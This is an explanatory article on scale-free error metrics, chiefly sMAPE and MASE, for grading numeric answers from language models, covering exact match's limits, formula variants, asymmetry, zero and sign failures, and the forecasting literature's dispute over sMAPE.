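# Scale-free forecasting error metrics (sMAPE and MASE) for scoring numeric answers from language models

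## Why numeric answers need more than exact match

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) and mean absolute scaled error (MASE) measure how far a set of numerical answers lies from the true values. Both divide the error by a quantity in the same unit, so the unit cancels. sMAPE uses the combined size of the answer and the true value, while MASE uses the average error of a naive forecast, such as repeating the last known value. Both metrics come from forecasting research, where statisticians wanted to compare methods across many series as different as factory sales and population counts. The best-known comparisons are the Makridakis competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The third, published in 2000, used sMAPE, and the fourth competition's ranking, over 100,000 series, used a score that combined sMAPE with MASE.

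Language models produce numbers such as ages, durations, dates, prices and forecasts. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. They commonly grade a number the way they grade a name, marking it correct only if it matches the reference.

### What exact match discards

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after light normalisation of the text. Its usual form goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark of more than 100,000 questions. Under its rule, a prediction is right if it matches any accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". This is strict even for answers in words. People scored only 77.0% on the test set, mostly because of differences in phrasing such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The rule is still in use. *Adaptive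 Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) puts answers into lower case, removes punctuation, collapses spaces and then checks whether the two strings are equal.

Exact match handles numbers badly. If punctuation is literally removed before the comparison, 3.5 becomes 35. Notation causes even more trouble. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) scored 1,000 scientific-notation responses from each of five systems, first with a strict comparison and then after applying a fixed rewriting rule that could handle forms such as "1.494 x 10^4 liters". The systems scored between 0.5% and 34.7% under the strict comparison and between 88.6% and 99.6% after the rewrite. Mistral Small 4 went from 5 correct answers to 996, although the rewrite changed none of its values.

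Better normalisation fixes that kind of failure, but EM still gives every wrong number the same zero, however small the error. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of office-type questions in which 99% of the answers are numerical, allows no error by default, so an answer of 543.1 million fails when the correct answer is 543 million, a difference of about 0.02%. The benchmark also reports accuracy at looser thresholds, and this answer passes at 0.1%, but an answer just outside a threshold still scores the same as one that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Errors that large do occur. In a separate tally of 301 remaining errors, *Same Quantity, Different Answer* found 99 that were off by a factor of exactly 1,000, and another 166 off by exactly 10 or 100. The pattern would fit a model that counts in a small unit but labels the result with a larger one, such as metres instead of centimetres.

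A two-question example from Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, shows what this does to a comparison of models. One question asks how many hours before anaesthesia with halothane a patient should stop taking levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease. The reference answer is 8. Model A answers 8 and Model B answers 24. The other question asks for the time difference in hours between the US East and West coasts, which is 3. Model A answers 5 and Model B answers 3. Each model has one right and one wrong, so both score 50% EM. Yet Model A is wrong by 2 hours in total and Model B by 16. (The paper's text gives 8 hours for Model B, but 24 minus 8 is 16.)

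Text metrics that usually give partial credit don't give it to answers made only of digits. *SQuAD* paired EM with F1, which measures the overlap in words between answer and reference. But an answer made only of digits is a single word, so the overlap is all or nothing. Abbood and colleagues note that F1 becomes a binary score for such answers, as do the related text metrics ROUGE and METEOR.

Near misses also deserve attention because some are hardly mistakes. *It's High Time*, a survey of question answering about time by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), uses the example "At what age did Obama win the Nobel Peace Prize?" Obama was born in 1961 and won in 2009, at age 48. The two years alone don't show whether his birthday had already passed, so 47 is a fair answer for a model with only that information, but it gets the same EM score as 84. Abbood and colleagues also cite evidence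 that language models tend to approximate the results of arithmetic. If so, a score that ignores closeness undervalues the models that approximate well. Piryani and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 fall short for temporal questions, though their complaint also covers coherence and depth of reasoning.

### Absolute error, MAE and MAPE

The obvious remedy is to measure the distance. Write $y_i$ for the true answer to question $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's answer and $n$ for the number of questions. The absolute error on one question is

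$$|\hat{y}_i - y_i|,$$

and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average over all of them:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

The vertical bars remove the sign of each error, so one answer ten too high and another ten too low don't average out to a perfect score. Without the sign, however, MAE doesn't show whether a model tends to overshoot or undershoot. In the hours example, MAE breaks the tie between the models, since Model A has an MAE of 1 hour and Model B has an MAE of 8 hours.

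That worked because both answers were in hours. Suppose instead that one answer is in days and the other is in years. Model C misses by 10 days on the first and 1 year on the second, while Model D misses by 3 days and 2 years. Averaging the numbers without their units gives C an error of 5.5 and D an error of 2.5, so D looks better. If the second answer is converted to days, C's average becomes 187.5 and D's becomes 366.5, so C looks better even though neither model's predictions have changed. Abbood and colleagues object that the MAE reported in earlier work on temporal questions is not comparable between answers in days and answers in years.

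Converting everything to days removes the ambiguity, but one question still dominates the score. Of D's 733 days of total error, 730 come from the question about years and only 3 from the other question. Forecasters had the same problem in the first Makridakis competition, which covered 1,001 series. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts how Zellner declared one method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE). RMSE is similar to MAE, but it squares the errors before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average. Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

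Armstrong and Collopy measured how unstable such rankings are. They ranked forecasting methods separately on five subsamples of series and checked how well the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and is about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for a percentage-based measure. Part of RMSE's instability comes from squaring the errors, which gives large ones extra weight, so rankings by MAE would probably be more stable. Series with large numbers still dominate both measures.

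Quantities of different kinds have no common unit to convert to. For example, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked language models for attributes including the lengths of rivers, in thousands of kilometres, and the sizes of social media followings, in millions of people.

Percentages offer a way out. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the size of the true value before averaging:

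$$\mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{|y_i|}.$$

Converting kilometres to metres multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by 1,000, so the result does not change. A metric is scale-free if it stays the same when the true value and the answer are both multiplied by the same conversion factor. Dividing by the true value also changes how much each error counts. In the hours example, Model A has a MAPE of 33% and Model B has a MAPE of 100%, a threefold gap compared with an eightfold gap in MAE. The gap is smaller because Model A's 2-hour error is a large share of the true answer of 3 hours.

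MAPE is undefined when the true value is zero and, as Armstrong and Collopy point out, it penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. If a quantity cannot be negative and its true value is 10, the lowest possible answer is 0, an error of 100%, whereas an answer of 40 has an error of 300%, and the error for overestimates has no upper limit. sMAPE is meant to correct this asymmetry by including the answer in the denominator along with the true value.

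### Durations, dates and the meaning of zero

Percentage errors also make sense only if zero means "none of the quantity", which matters a great deal for questions about time. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard account of the distinction between scales with and without such a zero. It classifies scales by which transformations preserve the information in the numbers.

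On a ratio scale, one can only multiply by a constant, as in going from inches to feet. Zero inches and zero feet are the same length, and twice as many inches is twice as long. On an interval scale, one can also add a constant, so that a new value $x'$ comes from an old value $x$ by

$$x' = ax + b.$$

On an interval scale, the zero is a convention. Centigrade and Fahrenheit are the familiar examples, and Stevens also gives calendar dates. Penn State's teaching page *Interval and Ratio Levels* uses the Gregorian and Islamic calendars, which start counting from different years. The year 2000 is therefore not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense. But periods of time are on a ratio scale, so twenty years is twice ten years in any calendar.

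If a model dates the first Moon landing to 1979 instead of 1969, its ten-year error is only 0.5% of 1969. If years are counted from 1900, the truth is 69, the answer is 79, and the same error becomes 14.5%. A model that gives 20 years for a duration of 10 is also wrong by ten years, but its error is 100%, whether measured in years or months. Mixing dates and durations in one percentage score would therefore make almost any answer to a date question look excellent. Abbood and colleagues treat percentage errors as undefined for dates and leave those questions out of their sMAPE scores.

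The absolute error in a date doesn't depend on the calendar's arbitrary starting point, because subtraction cancels it. The gap between 1969 and 1979 is ten years, and it is still ten years if we count from 1900 and write the dates as 69 and 79. The error is a duration, which has a true zero even though the date does not.

Stevens also describes nominal scales, where numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. EM is the right score for these because numerical closeness has no meaning: player 10 is no closer to player 11 than to player 99. The same is true of postcodes and account numbers.

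### Four families of error metric

The forecasting statistician Rob Hyndman sorts error metrics into four families, according to what, if anything, goes under the error as a divisor.

| Family | Divisor | Examples | On calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-dependent | None | MAE, RMSE | Usable, but the score is in years |
| Percentage | The truth, or the truth and the answer together | MAPE, sMAPE | Depends on where the calendar starts |
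| Relative | The error of a benchmark method on the same item | Relative absolute error | Usable unless the benchmark is exactly right |
| Scaled | The average error of a naive baseline on reference data | MASE | Usable unless the baseline never errs |

Armstrong and Collopy proposed the relative absolute error, which divides a forecast's absolute error by that of a "random walk", the forecast that nothing will change. If the actual value is 115, the forecast 120 and the random walk 105, the result is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, so the forecast's error was half that of assuming no change. The division corrects for difficulty as well as for the unit, since a series that hardly moves is easy for the random walk too. But the random walk is sometimes exactly right or very close by chance, which makes the ratio infinite or enormous, so Armstrong and Collopy capped it at 10.

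Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE as another way to address the same weakness. MASE divides the forecast error by the naive baseline's average error over past data, so one unusually accurate baseline forecast has little effect on the score. As the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains, the error and its divisor are both on the scale of the original data, so their ratio is independent of that scale.

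sMAPE is a percentage error and MASE is a scaled error, but papers on language models tend to blur this distinction. Abbood and colleagues call both metrics "scale-free", and *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* calls sMAPE "scale-independent". These labels are correct in that neither metric changes when kilometres are converted to metres. However, shifting the zero point changes sMAPE but not MASE. Counting years from 1900 instead of using Gregorian years raises the sMAPE of the Moon-landing answer from 0.25% to 6.8%. If a naive baseline misses comparable dates by 20 years on average, the answer's scaled error is 0.5 under either count.

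## Symmetric mean absolute percentage error and its flaws

Forecasters introduced sMAPE to correct MAPE's bias in favour of low forecasts, which J. Scott Armstrong had complained about in 1985. *Accuracy measures* (Makridakis, 1993) illustrates the bias with two forecasts that are both off by 50 but score differently because MAPE divides the error by the true value. If the truth is 100 and the forecast is 150, the error is 50 out of 100, or 50%. If the truth is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

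Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, argue that Makridakis's example goes beyond what Armstrong had in mind. sMAPE divides the error by the sum of the truth and the answer. In his example that sum is 250 whichever number is the truth, so both forecasts score 20% and the inequality disappears. Armstrong, however, was comparing different forecasts of one true value. In that case sMAPE evens out only the extremes, since a forecast of zero scores 100% and ever larger overestimates approach 100%. Forecasts that miss by the same amount, such as 90 and 110 for a truth of 100, still get different scores.

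Even specialists like Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler stated MAPE's bias backwards in their 2006 paper, as Hyndman admits in *Errors on percentage errors* on his blog, Hyndsight. Forecasters define an error as the truth minus the forecast, so a "positive error" means the forecast is too low. Hyndman thinks he and Koehler probably had the opposite in mind.

### One name, several formulas

The version that Abbood and colleagues applied to language models is

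$$\mathrm{sMAPE} = 100\% \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of a single answer. The average runs from 0% for a perfect set of answers to 100%. Two extra rules cover the cases where the formula gives no number. An answer that the scoring program cannot read as a number or duration counts as 100%, and an answer of zero to a question whose true answer is zero counts as 0%.

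Other versions differ in ways that can change a score completely. Armstrong's "adjusted MAPE" of 1985 divided the error by the plain average of truth and forecast. Flores halved that measure in 1986. In 1993 Makridakis used the absolute value of the sum of truth and forecast and called the result the "symmetric MAPE", without crediting Armstrong. Makridakis and Hibon (2000), reporting on the third Makridakis competition (M3), went back to a formula equivalent to Armstrong's. In an unpublished 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of truth and forecast separately before adding them, and dropped the multiplication by 100. The table uses Hyndsight's account of these formulas and adds two worked examples.

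| Version | Divisor | True range | Truth 100, answer 150 | Truth 10, answer −11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted MAPE, 1985 | $(y+\hat{y})/2$ | No limit either way | 40% | −4,200% |
| Halved version, 1986 | $y+\hat{y}$ | No limit either way | 20% | −2,100% |
| Symmetric MAPE, 1993 | $\lvert y+\hat{y}\rvert/2$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 40% | 4,200% |
| M3 competition, 2000 | $(y+\hat{y})/2$ | No limit either way | 40% | −4,200% |
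| Working paper, 2004 | $(\lvert y\rvert+\lvert\hat{y}\rvert)/2$ | 0 to 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Version used here | $\lvert y\rvert+\lvert\hat{y}\rvert$ | 0 to 100% | 20% | 100% |

The last column shows why the absolute values matter. The truth and the answer nearly cancel when added, so the divisor is tiny, and in three of the versions it is also negative. In an average, a score of −4,200% would cancel out twenty-one scores of 200%. Armstrong gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200%, Flores gave an upper limit of 100% for his, and Makridakis and Hibon gave −200% to 200%. All of these limits are wrong once negative numbers are allowed. Hyndman and Koehler pointed out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that sMAPE can be negative, although it is supposed to be an absolute error.

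If no true value or forecast is negative, the versions of sMAPE differ only by constant factors. The M3 data were all positive, but some competing forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula affected the results. Hyndman could not reproduce the published scores with any of the definitions and doesn't know how the organisers calculated them.

The fixed factors also cause trouble, because both scales are in current use and authors seldom say which one they are using. Oracle's *sMAPE*, a page of software documentation, gives the 0 to 100% formula. So does *Spatio-temporal visualization and forecasting of PM10*, a study of air pollution in Brazil, although its text describes the values as lying between zero and one. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) starts from the 0 to 200% formula. Suppose one paper reports an sMAPE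 of 15% on the 0 to 100% scale and another reports 20% on the 0 to 200% scale. The second result is better despite its higher number, because it equals 10% on the first paper's scale.

Software implementations of sMAPE also differ. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for sMAPE*, which documents a ready-made function for people who evaluate language models, follows Chen and Yang. Permetrics' *SMAPE* explains that the Python library includes four variants because the literature conflicts. It attributes to Armstrong a formula with absolute values in the divisor, but according to Hyndman, Armstrong's formula had none. *Using meta-learning to recommend an appropriate time-series forecasting model* still uses one of the riskier forms, dividing by the absolute value of the sum, as Makridakis did in 1993, but without the factor of two. This form is harmless for positive data but has no upper limit if the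 forecast and actual value can have different signs. A published sMAPE is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

### What the score measures for positive numbers

When the truth and the answer are both positive, sMAPE depends only on the ratio between them. Write $r = \hat{y}/y$ for the answer divided by the truth. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $y$ gives

$$\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{\hat{y}+y} = \frac{|r-1|}{r+1}.$$

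Replacing $r$ with $1/r$ leaves the value unchanged, so an answer that is twice the truth and one that is half the truth both score 33.3%.

Logarithms make the shape of this function clearer. Let $u = \ln r$, so that $r = e^u$, and take an answer above the truth. Multiplying the top and bottom by $e^{-u/2}$ gives

$$\frac{e^u-1}{e^u+1} = \frac{e^{u/2}-e^{-u/2}}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}} = \tanh\left(\frac{u}{2}\right).$$

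For an answer below the truth, $u$ is negative and the absolute value reverses the sign, so in general the score is $\tanh(|\ln r|/2)$. Each tenfold increase in error adds the same amount to $|\ln r|$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost linearly at first and then flattens out just below 1, so sMAPE separates small errors well but hardly separates huge ones.

| Answer wrong by a factor of | sMAPE, either direction | MAPE if too high | MAPE if too low |
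|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.8% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 200% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 900% | 90% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 9,900% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99,900% | 99.9% |

The first row also shows why the factor of two is useful. Near zero, $\tanh(u/2)$ is almost exactly $u/2$, so without the factor an answer that is 10% off scores about 5%. With the factor, which gives the 0 to 200% scale, it scores about 10%, as most readers would expect of a "percentage error". However, the maximum of 200% is harder to explain.

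sMAPE's flattening of large errors can be useful. In a benchmark of 100 questions, one answer that is a thousand times too large adds about 1 percentage point to the average sMAPE. The same answer adds 999 points to the average MAPE, so the other 99 answers barely affect it. Chen and colleagues count sMAPE's resistance to outliers as an advantage, separate from the question of its symmetry. This resistance helps when scoring language models, which sometimes err by a factor of exactly 1,000 when they mishandle a unit.

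The same flattening makes large errors hard to tell apart. Abbood and colleagues describe a question about how many days the Mars helicopter Ingenuity took to reach the planet, with a reference answer of 418. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, made an arithmetic mistake and answered 0.057 days, or about 82 minutes. The sMAPE for this answer is 99.97%. An answer of 4.18 days would have been wrong by a factor of 100 instead of more than 7,000, but would still have scored 98.0%. An unreadable answer scores 100%, only slightly worse than either of these wrong answers.

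An average sMAPE is also ambiguous. A model could score 20% by always answering with one and a half times the true value, or by answering four fifths of the questions perfectly and giving unreadable output for the rest. Taking the median instead doesn't help much. Abbood and colleagues tried it and got many scores of exactly 0 or 100.

Reporting EM alongside sMAPE distinguishes those two models, because the first has an EM of 0% and the second has an EM of 80%. Each exact answer contributes 0% to the sMAPE average and every other answer contributes at most 100%, so sMAPE can be at most 100% minus EM. Abbood and colleagues give the example of two models that both have an EM of 80% but have sMAPEs of 1% and 20%. The second is at the limit, so each of its wrong answers has the maximum error of 100%. At an EM of 20%, sMAPE can be anywhere from just above 0% to 80%, so it adds the most information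 about models with low EM.

### High answers and low answers

The word "symmetric" invites the belief that missing by 10 on the high side costs the same as missing by 10 on the low side. It doesn't. With a truth of 100, an answer of 110 gives 10 divided by 210, while an answer of 90 gives 10 divided by 190. Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, showed that the measure is "far from symmetric" in this sense, especially for large errors. Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on M3. These are the scores for a truth of 100:

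| Distance from the truth | Answer too high | Answer too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 90 | 31.0% | 81.8% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 100% |

The lower answer always scores worse because it makes the divisor smaller. Goodwin and Lawton also showed that sMAPE can fall while the absolute error rises. In the table, an answer of 50 misses by 50 and scores 33.3%, while an answer of 190 misses by 90 but gets a better score of 31.0%.

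If the true value is 100, MAPE gives answers of 90 and 110 the same error, 10%, because it is symmetric in distance. sMAPE is symmetric in ratio, so it gives 50 and 200 the same error. No reasonable score can have both symmetries, because it would have to score 50 the same as both 150 and 200. It would then treat 150 and 200 as equally wrong, although 200 is further from 100 in both distance and ratio.

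Much of the confusion arises because writers don't say which symmetry they mean. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of evaluation methods, says that over- and underestimates "of the same magnitude" contribute identically to sMAPE. This is true if the estimates are off by the same factor, but not if they are off by the same distance, which is how most readers would take the phrase. Abbood and colleagues more carefully describe sMAPE as more symmetric than MAPE but still biased against underestimates.

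Hyndman finds the argument over symmetry unhelpful, because whether symmetry matters, and on which scale, depends entirely on the problem. That seems right. Half and double are about equally bad guesses for the population of an ancient city. But when estimating how many minutes are left until a train leaves, the size of the error in minutes matters more than the ratio. The direction matters too, because overestimating means missing the train, yet sMAPE penalizes an overestimate less than an underestimate of the same size.

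The bias can decide a close comparison between models. If one model's answers are always 20% too high and another's are always 20% too low, their MAPEs are equal, but their sMAPEs are 9.1% and 11.1%. Abbood and colleagues also warn that sMAPE is hard to compare between experiments because the divisor contains the model's own answers. Two models that make equally large errors on the same questions can have those errors divided by different amounts.

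Forecasters also worry that people will exploit such a bias by shading their forecasts to suit the metric. Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, dismissed this as a myth in an opinion piece in Foresight (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners. About 20 years earlier, he led a consulting team that found demand forecasts too high in every business it observed, whichever accuracy measure the business used. The sales and marketing teams believed in their own plans, and Bower suspects that few of them knew how the measure was calculated. This is one practitioner's experience, and it concerns people who may not have known the formula. A program that trains or selects models by minimising sMAPE uses the formula directly, so the formula's bias can affect the outcome.

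### Zeros, signs and small numbers

If the true answer is zero, the error and the divisor both equal the size of the model's answer, so every non-zero answer scores 100%. If a person has no children, for example, an answer of 1 scores as badly as an answer of 50. An answer of zero likewise scores 100% whether the true answer is 1 or 1,000.

This problem arises in intermittent series, such as daily sales of a rarely bought spare part. On a day with no sales, a forecast of 0.1 is very good and a forecast of 500 is terrible, but both score 100%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) concludes that anyone who uses sMAPE on such data needs a forecasting method that predicts exact zeros, because a good forecast close to zero scores no better than a bad one.

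When the truth and the answer are both zero, the fraction is 0/0, so the evaluator has to choose how to score the item. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* mentions leaving such items out or adding a small constant to the divisor. Abbood and colleagues count them as perfect. The choice can change the average a great deal. If a model correctly answers zero to five questions and has a 20% error on each of five others, its sMAPE is 10% when the zeros count as perfect and 20% when they are left out.

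sMAPE fails in a similar way when the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs. The distance between them then equals the sum of their absolute values, so the score is 100% however close they are. If an economy grew by 0.1% in a quarter, a forecast of −0.1% scores 100%, while a forecast of 3% gets a better score, 93.5%, despite being much further off. sMAPE can therefore rank forecasts in the wrong order for quantities that cross zero, such as growth rates, profits and changes in temperature.

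The formula works for small positive numbers, but the score becomes sensitive to tiny differences. An answer that is one too high scores 33.3% if the truth is 1, 5.3% if it is 9 and 1.2% if it is 40. This is often reasonable, because a year is a larger share of a toddler's age than of an adult's. It is less reasonable when the error comes from an ambiguity unrelated to the size of the number, such as the unknown birthday in the question about Obama's age. That uncertainty is the same for a child actor as for a president, but mistaking 5 for 6 scores 9.1% and mistaking 47 for 48 scores 1.1%. A benchmark with many short durations will therefore produce higher sMAPEs than one with long durations, even if the models make the same off-by-one errors.

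### Changes of unit and changes of zero

Changing the units does not change sMAPE, because the conversion factor cancels as it does in MAPE. If the true duration is 9 years and the model answers 18, the score is 33.3%. In months the numbers are 108 and 216, and the score is still 33.3%.

This holds for exact conversions but not for rounded ones. Suppose the truth is 1.4 years and the answer is 1.6 years, which scores 6.7%. Rounding both to whole months gives 17 and 19, which scores 5.6%, while rounding both to whole years gives 1 and 2, which scores 33.3%. A benchmark that requires answers in whole years can therefore give much higher scores than one that requires whole months, even when the estimates are identical before rounding.

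Adding a constant changes the score even without rounding. For positive numbers, adding $b$ to both leaves the distance as it was but adds $2b$ to the divisor:

$$\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{\hat{y}+y+2b}.$$

A large enough offset $b$ can make any error look negligible, as it does with the date of the Moon landing. Similarly, answering 2018 when the correct year is 2009 gives an error of 0.2%, but if years are counted from 2000, the same answer is 18 instead of 9 and the error is 33.3%.

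Turning full dates into day counts doesn't solve this. Computer systems commonly count time from the start of 1970. On that count, 1 January 2024 is day 19,723 and 1 January 2025 is day 20,089, so mistaking one for the other gives an sMAPE of only 0.9%. But 31 December 1969 is day −1 and 2 January 1970 is day 1, so confusing them gives 100% because the counts have opposite signs, although the dates are two days apart.

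Ordinary temperature scales have the same defect, and even a standard unit conversion changes the score. A forecast of 20°C for a day that reached 10°C scores 33.3%. The same forecast scores 15.3% in Fahrenheit (68 against 50) and 1.7% in kelvin. Even though kelvin has a true zero, 1.7% is not a sensible score for a forecast that predicted a warm day when the day was cool.

### The dispute over whether to use it

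Most of the specialist literature on sMAPE is critical, but Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen give a principled argument for the formula in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*. They ask why one should divide by the average of the forecast and the recorded value, when dividing by the larger of the two, for example, would also remove the unit and avoid infinite scores. Their answer begins by treating the recorded value as an estimate too, because no measurement is perfectly accurate.

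They say that a number $x$ approximates a value $v$ with relative accuracy $\varepsilon$ if

$$v(1-\varepsilon) \le x \le v(1+\varepsilon).$$

Given a measurement and a forecast, they look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which both could be approximations of the same unknown value. Call the smaller number $x$ and the larger one $y$. The unknown value cannot be greater than $x/(1-\varepsilon)$, or $x$ would be too far below it. It cannot be less than $y/(1+\varepsilon)$, or $y$ would be too far above it. A suitable value exists only if the lower limit doesn't exceed the upper one:

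$$\frac{y}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{x}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Multiplying out gives $y - x \le \varepsilon(x+y)$, so the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is $(y-x)/(x+y)$. This is the 0 to 100% version of sMAPE. For 100 and 150, the score is 20%, because 100 is 20% below the common value of 125 and 150 is 20% above it.

The derivation gives sMAPE a clear meaning for non-negative numbers. This interpretation fits measured quantities such as the length of a river, where the reference figure is uncertain. It fits less well when the reference answer is exact, as with the number of days between two given dates, because there is no reason to look for a compromise value between the truth and the model's answer.

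Kreinovich and colleagues also derived a version that allows for a fixed absolute error $\delta$ in each number:

$$\frac{\max(|x-y|-2\delta,\ 0)}{x+y}.$$

This could help with the birthday problem. Setting $\delta$ to half a year reduces every one-year discrepancy to zero, at age 5 as well as at 48, including those that are real mistakes. It also subtracts a year from every larger error, so a two-year error counts half as much as before. And because $\delta$ has a unit, anyone who converts the data must convert $\delta$ as well.

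Other repairs deal with values at or near zero. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* included a constant of 0.1 in the divisor because its sales data contained values close to zero that made sMAPE unstable. Such a constant can undo the metric's main benefit by making the score depend on the unit again, unless the constant is converted too. If a scorer simply adds 0.1 to the divisor, a true distance of 0.01 kilometres and an answer of 0.02 give a score of 7.7%. In metres the numbers are 10 and 20, the constant hardly matters, and the score is 33.2%.

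Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi divide the model's error by the sum of that error and the error of a simple benchmark forecast, rather than by the sum of the model's answer and the truth. Answers equally far above and below the truth then get the same score. If the truth is 100 and the benchmark misses by 20, answers of 90 and 110 both score 10 / (10 + 20), or 33.3%. The score still cannot exceed 100%, and it also works when the true value is zero. However, someone has to supply a sensible benchmark forecast for every item.

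The dispute returned in 2025, forty years after Armstrong's complaint, when Foresight ran a special feature on symmetric MAPE. *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) opened the feature with the history. The forecaster Slawek Smyl then proposed a variant called msMAPE in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025). It is intended for series that contain either large values or many zeros, as long as the truths and forecasts are non-negative. According to Chen and colleagues, Chen and Yang's 2004 paper already contained a modified sMAPE with the same abbreviation, which adds a term to the divisor to limit the effect of zeros but leaves the asymmetry in place. Readers therefore need to check which measure "msMAPE" refers to.

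Stephan Kolassa closed the feature with *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a response to Smyl in which he called for forecasters to simulate how an error metric behaves in a variety of situations. This is especially good advice for sMAPE, because its failures at zero and across signs are hard to see in the formula but become obvious when you try a few values.

A year later, in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, Kolassa (2026) called sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous" and said that nobody should use it. Kolassa mainly disputes the belief that sMAPE suits slow-selling products because, unlike MAPE, it can handle zeros. Kolassa objects that when actual sales are zero, the score is 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, whatever the forecast. Kolassa also criticises the forecasts that sMAPE rewards when the outcome is uncertain. For products that rarely sell, the rewarded forecast can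 be zero, which is useless.

The two adjectives seem to apply to different kinds of data. MAPE works when the true values stay well away from zero, so sMAPE is unnecessary there. When zeros are common, sMAPE is dangerous because it produces a misleading number. Hyndman would use the original MAPE where it makes sense and MASE otherwise, and sees little point in sMAPE except for comparing new methods with the published M3 results. He adds that even this use is unnecessary, because the original M3 forecasts are available in an R package and anyone can rescore them with another metric.

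For scoring language models, Kolassa's claim that sMAPE is dangerous is more convincing than his claim that it is unnecessary. Counts, growth rates and calendar dates all lead to the failures described above, and a benchmark's designers can check for such questions before choosing a metric. But Kolassa and Hyndman write about forecasts, which are seldom wrong by a factor of 1,000. Language models do make such errors, and a single one can dominate an average MAPE. sMAPE's upper limit is therefore a practical advantage over MAPE when the answers are positive durations, prices or lengths.

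Neither metric accounts for how hard the question was, even on data that suit them. Chen and colleagues mention a stock price prediction model by Esfahanipour and Aghamiri with an average percentage error of only 1.3%. The price moved by about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been slightly more accurate.

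## Mean absolute scaled error and why a naive baseline removes the unit

Dividing the stock-price model's 1.3% error by the price's usual daily movement of 1.2% gives roughly 1.08. MASE uses the same kind of division, but with errors in their original unit and the usual movement calculated from past data.

### From past changes to a scaled error

The calculation starts with a training series, the past values $y_1,\dots,y_T$ that were available before the forecasts began. The naive forecast for each of these values is the value before it, so its error is the size of the change between the two. The average of these changes is the scale $Q$:

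$$Q = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|.$$

There are $T-1$ changes because the first value has no predecessor. A model then forecasts the next $H$ values. Dividing each absolute error by $Q$ gives an absolute scaled error, and MASE is the mean of these:

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}|}{Q} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{Q}.$$

Suppose the midday temperature on five successive days was 10, 12, 11, 15 and 13°C. Ignoring sign, the daily changes are 2, 1, 4 and 2 degrees, so their mean, $Q$, is 9/4 = 2.25 degrees. A model forecasts 14°C for each of the next two days, and the temperatures turn out to be 16°C and 12°C. Both errors are 2 degrees, so MASE is 2/2.25 = 0.89, which means the model's average error was 89% of the average daily change over the first five days.

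These two errors count the same, even though one forecast was too low and the other too high, and one day was warmer than the other. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes scaled errors as symmetric in both respects. sMAPE, by contrast, gives 6.7% for the first day and 7.7% for the second, only because the second day was cooler.

On a single series, MASE ranks models in the same order as MAE because it divides every model's error by the same number. The order can change when an evaluator averages the MASE scores of several series. Suppose one product's monthly sales usually change by 500 units and another's by 2. Model E misses by 400 units on the first product and 3 on the second, and Model F by 450 and 1. E has the lower MAE, 201.5 against 225.5, because the errors on the first product are much larger and largely determine the average. F has the lower MASE, 0.70 against 1.15,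 because relative to each product's usual change, F is slightly worse on the first product and much better on the second.

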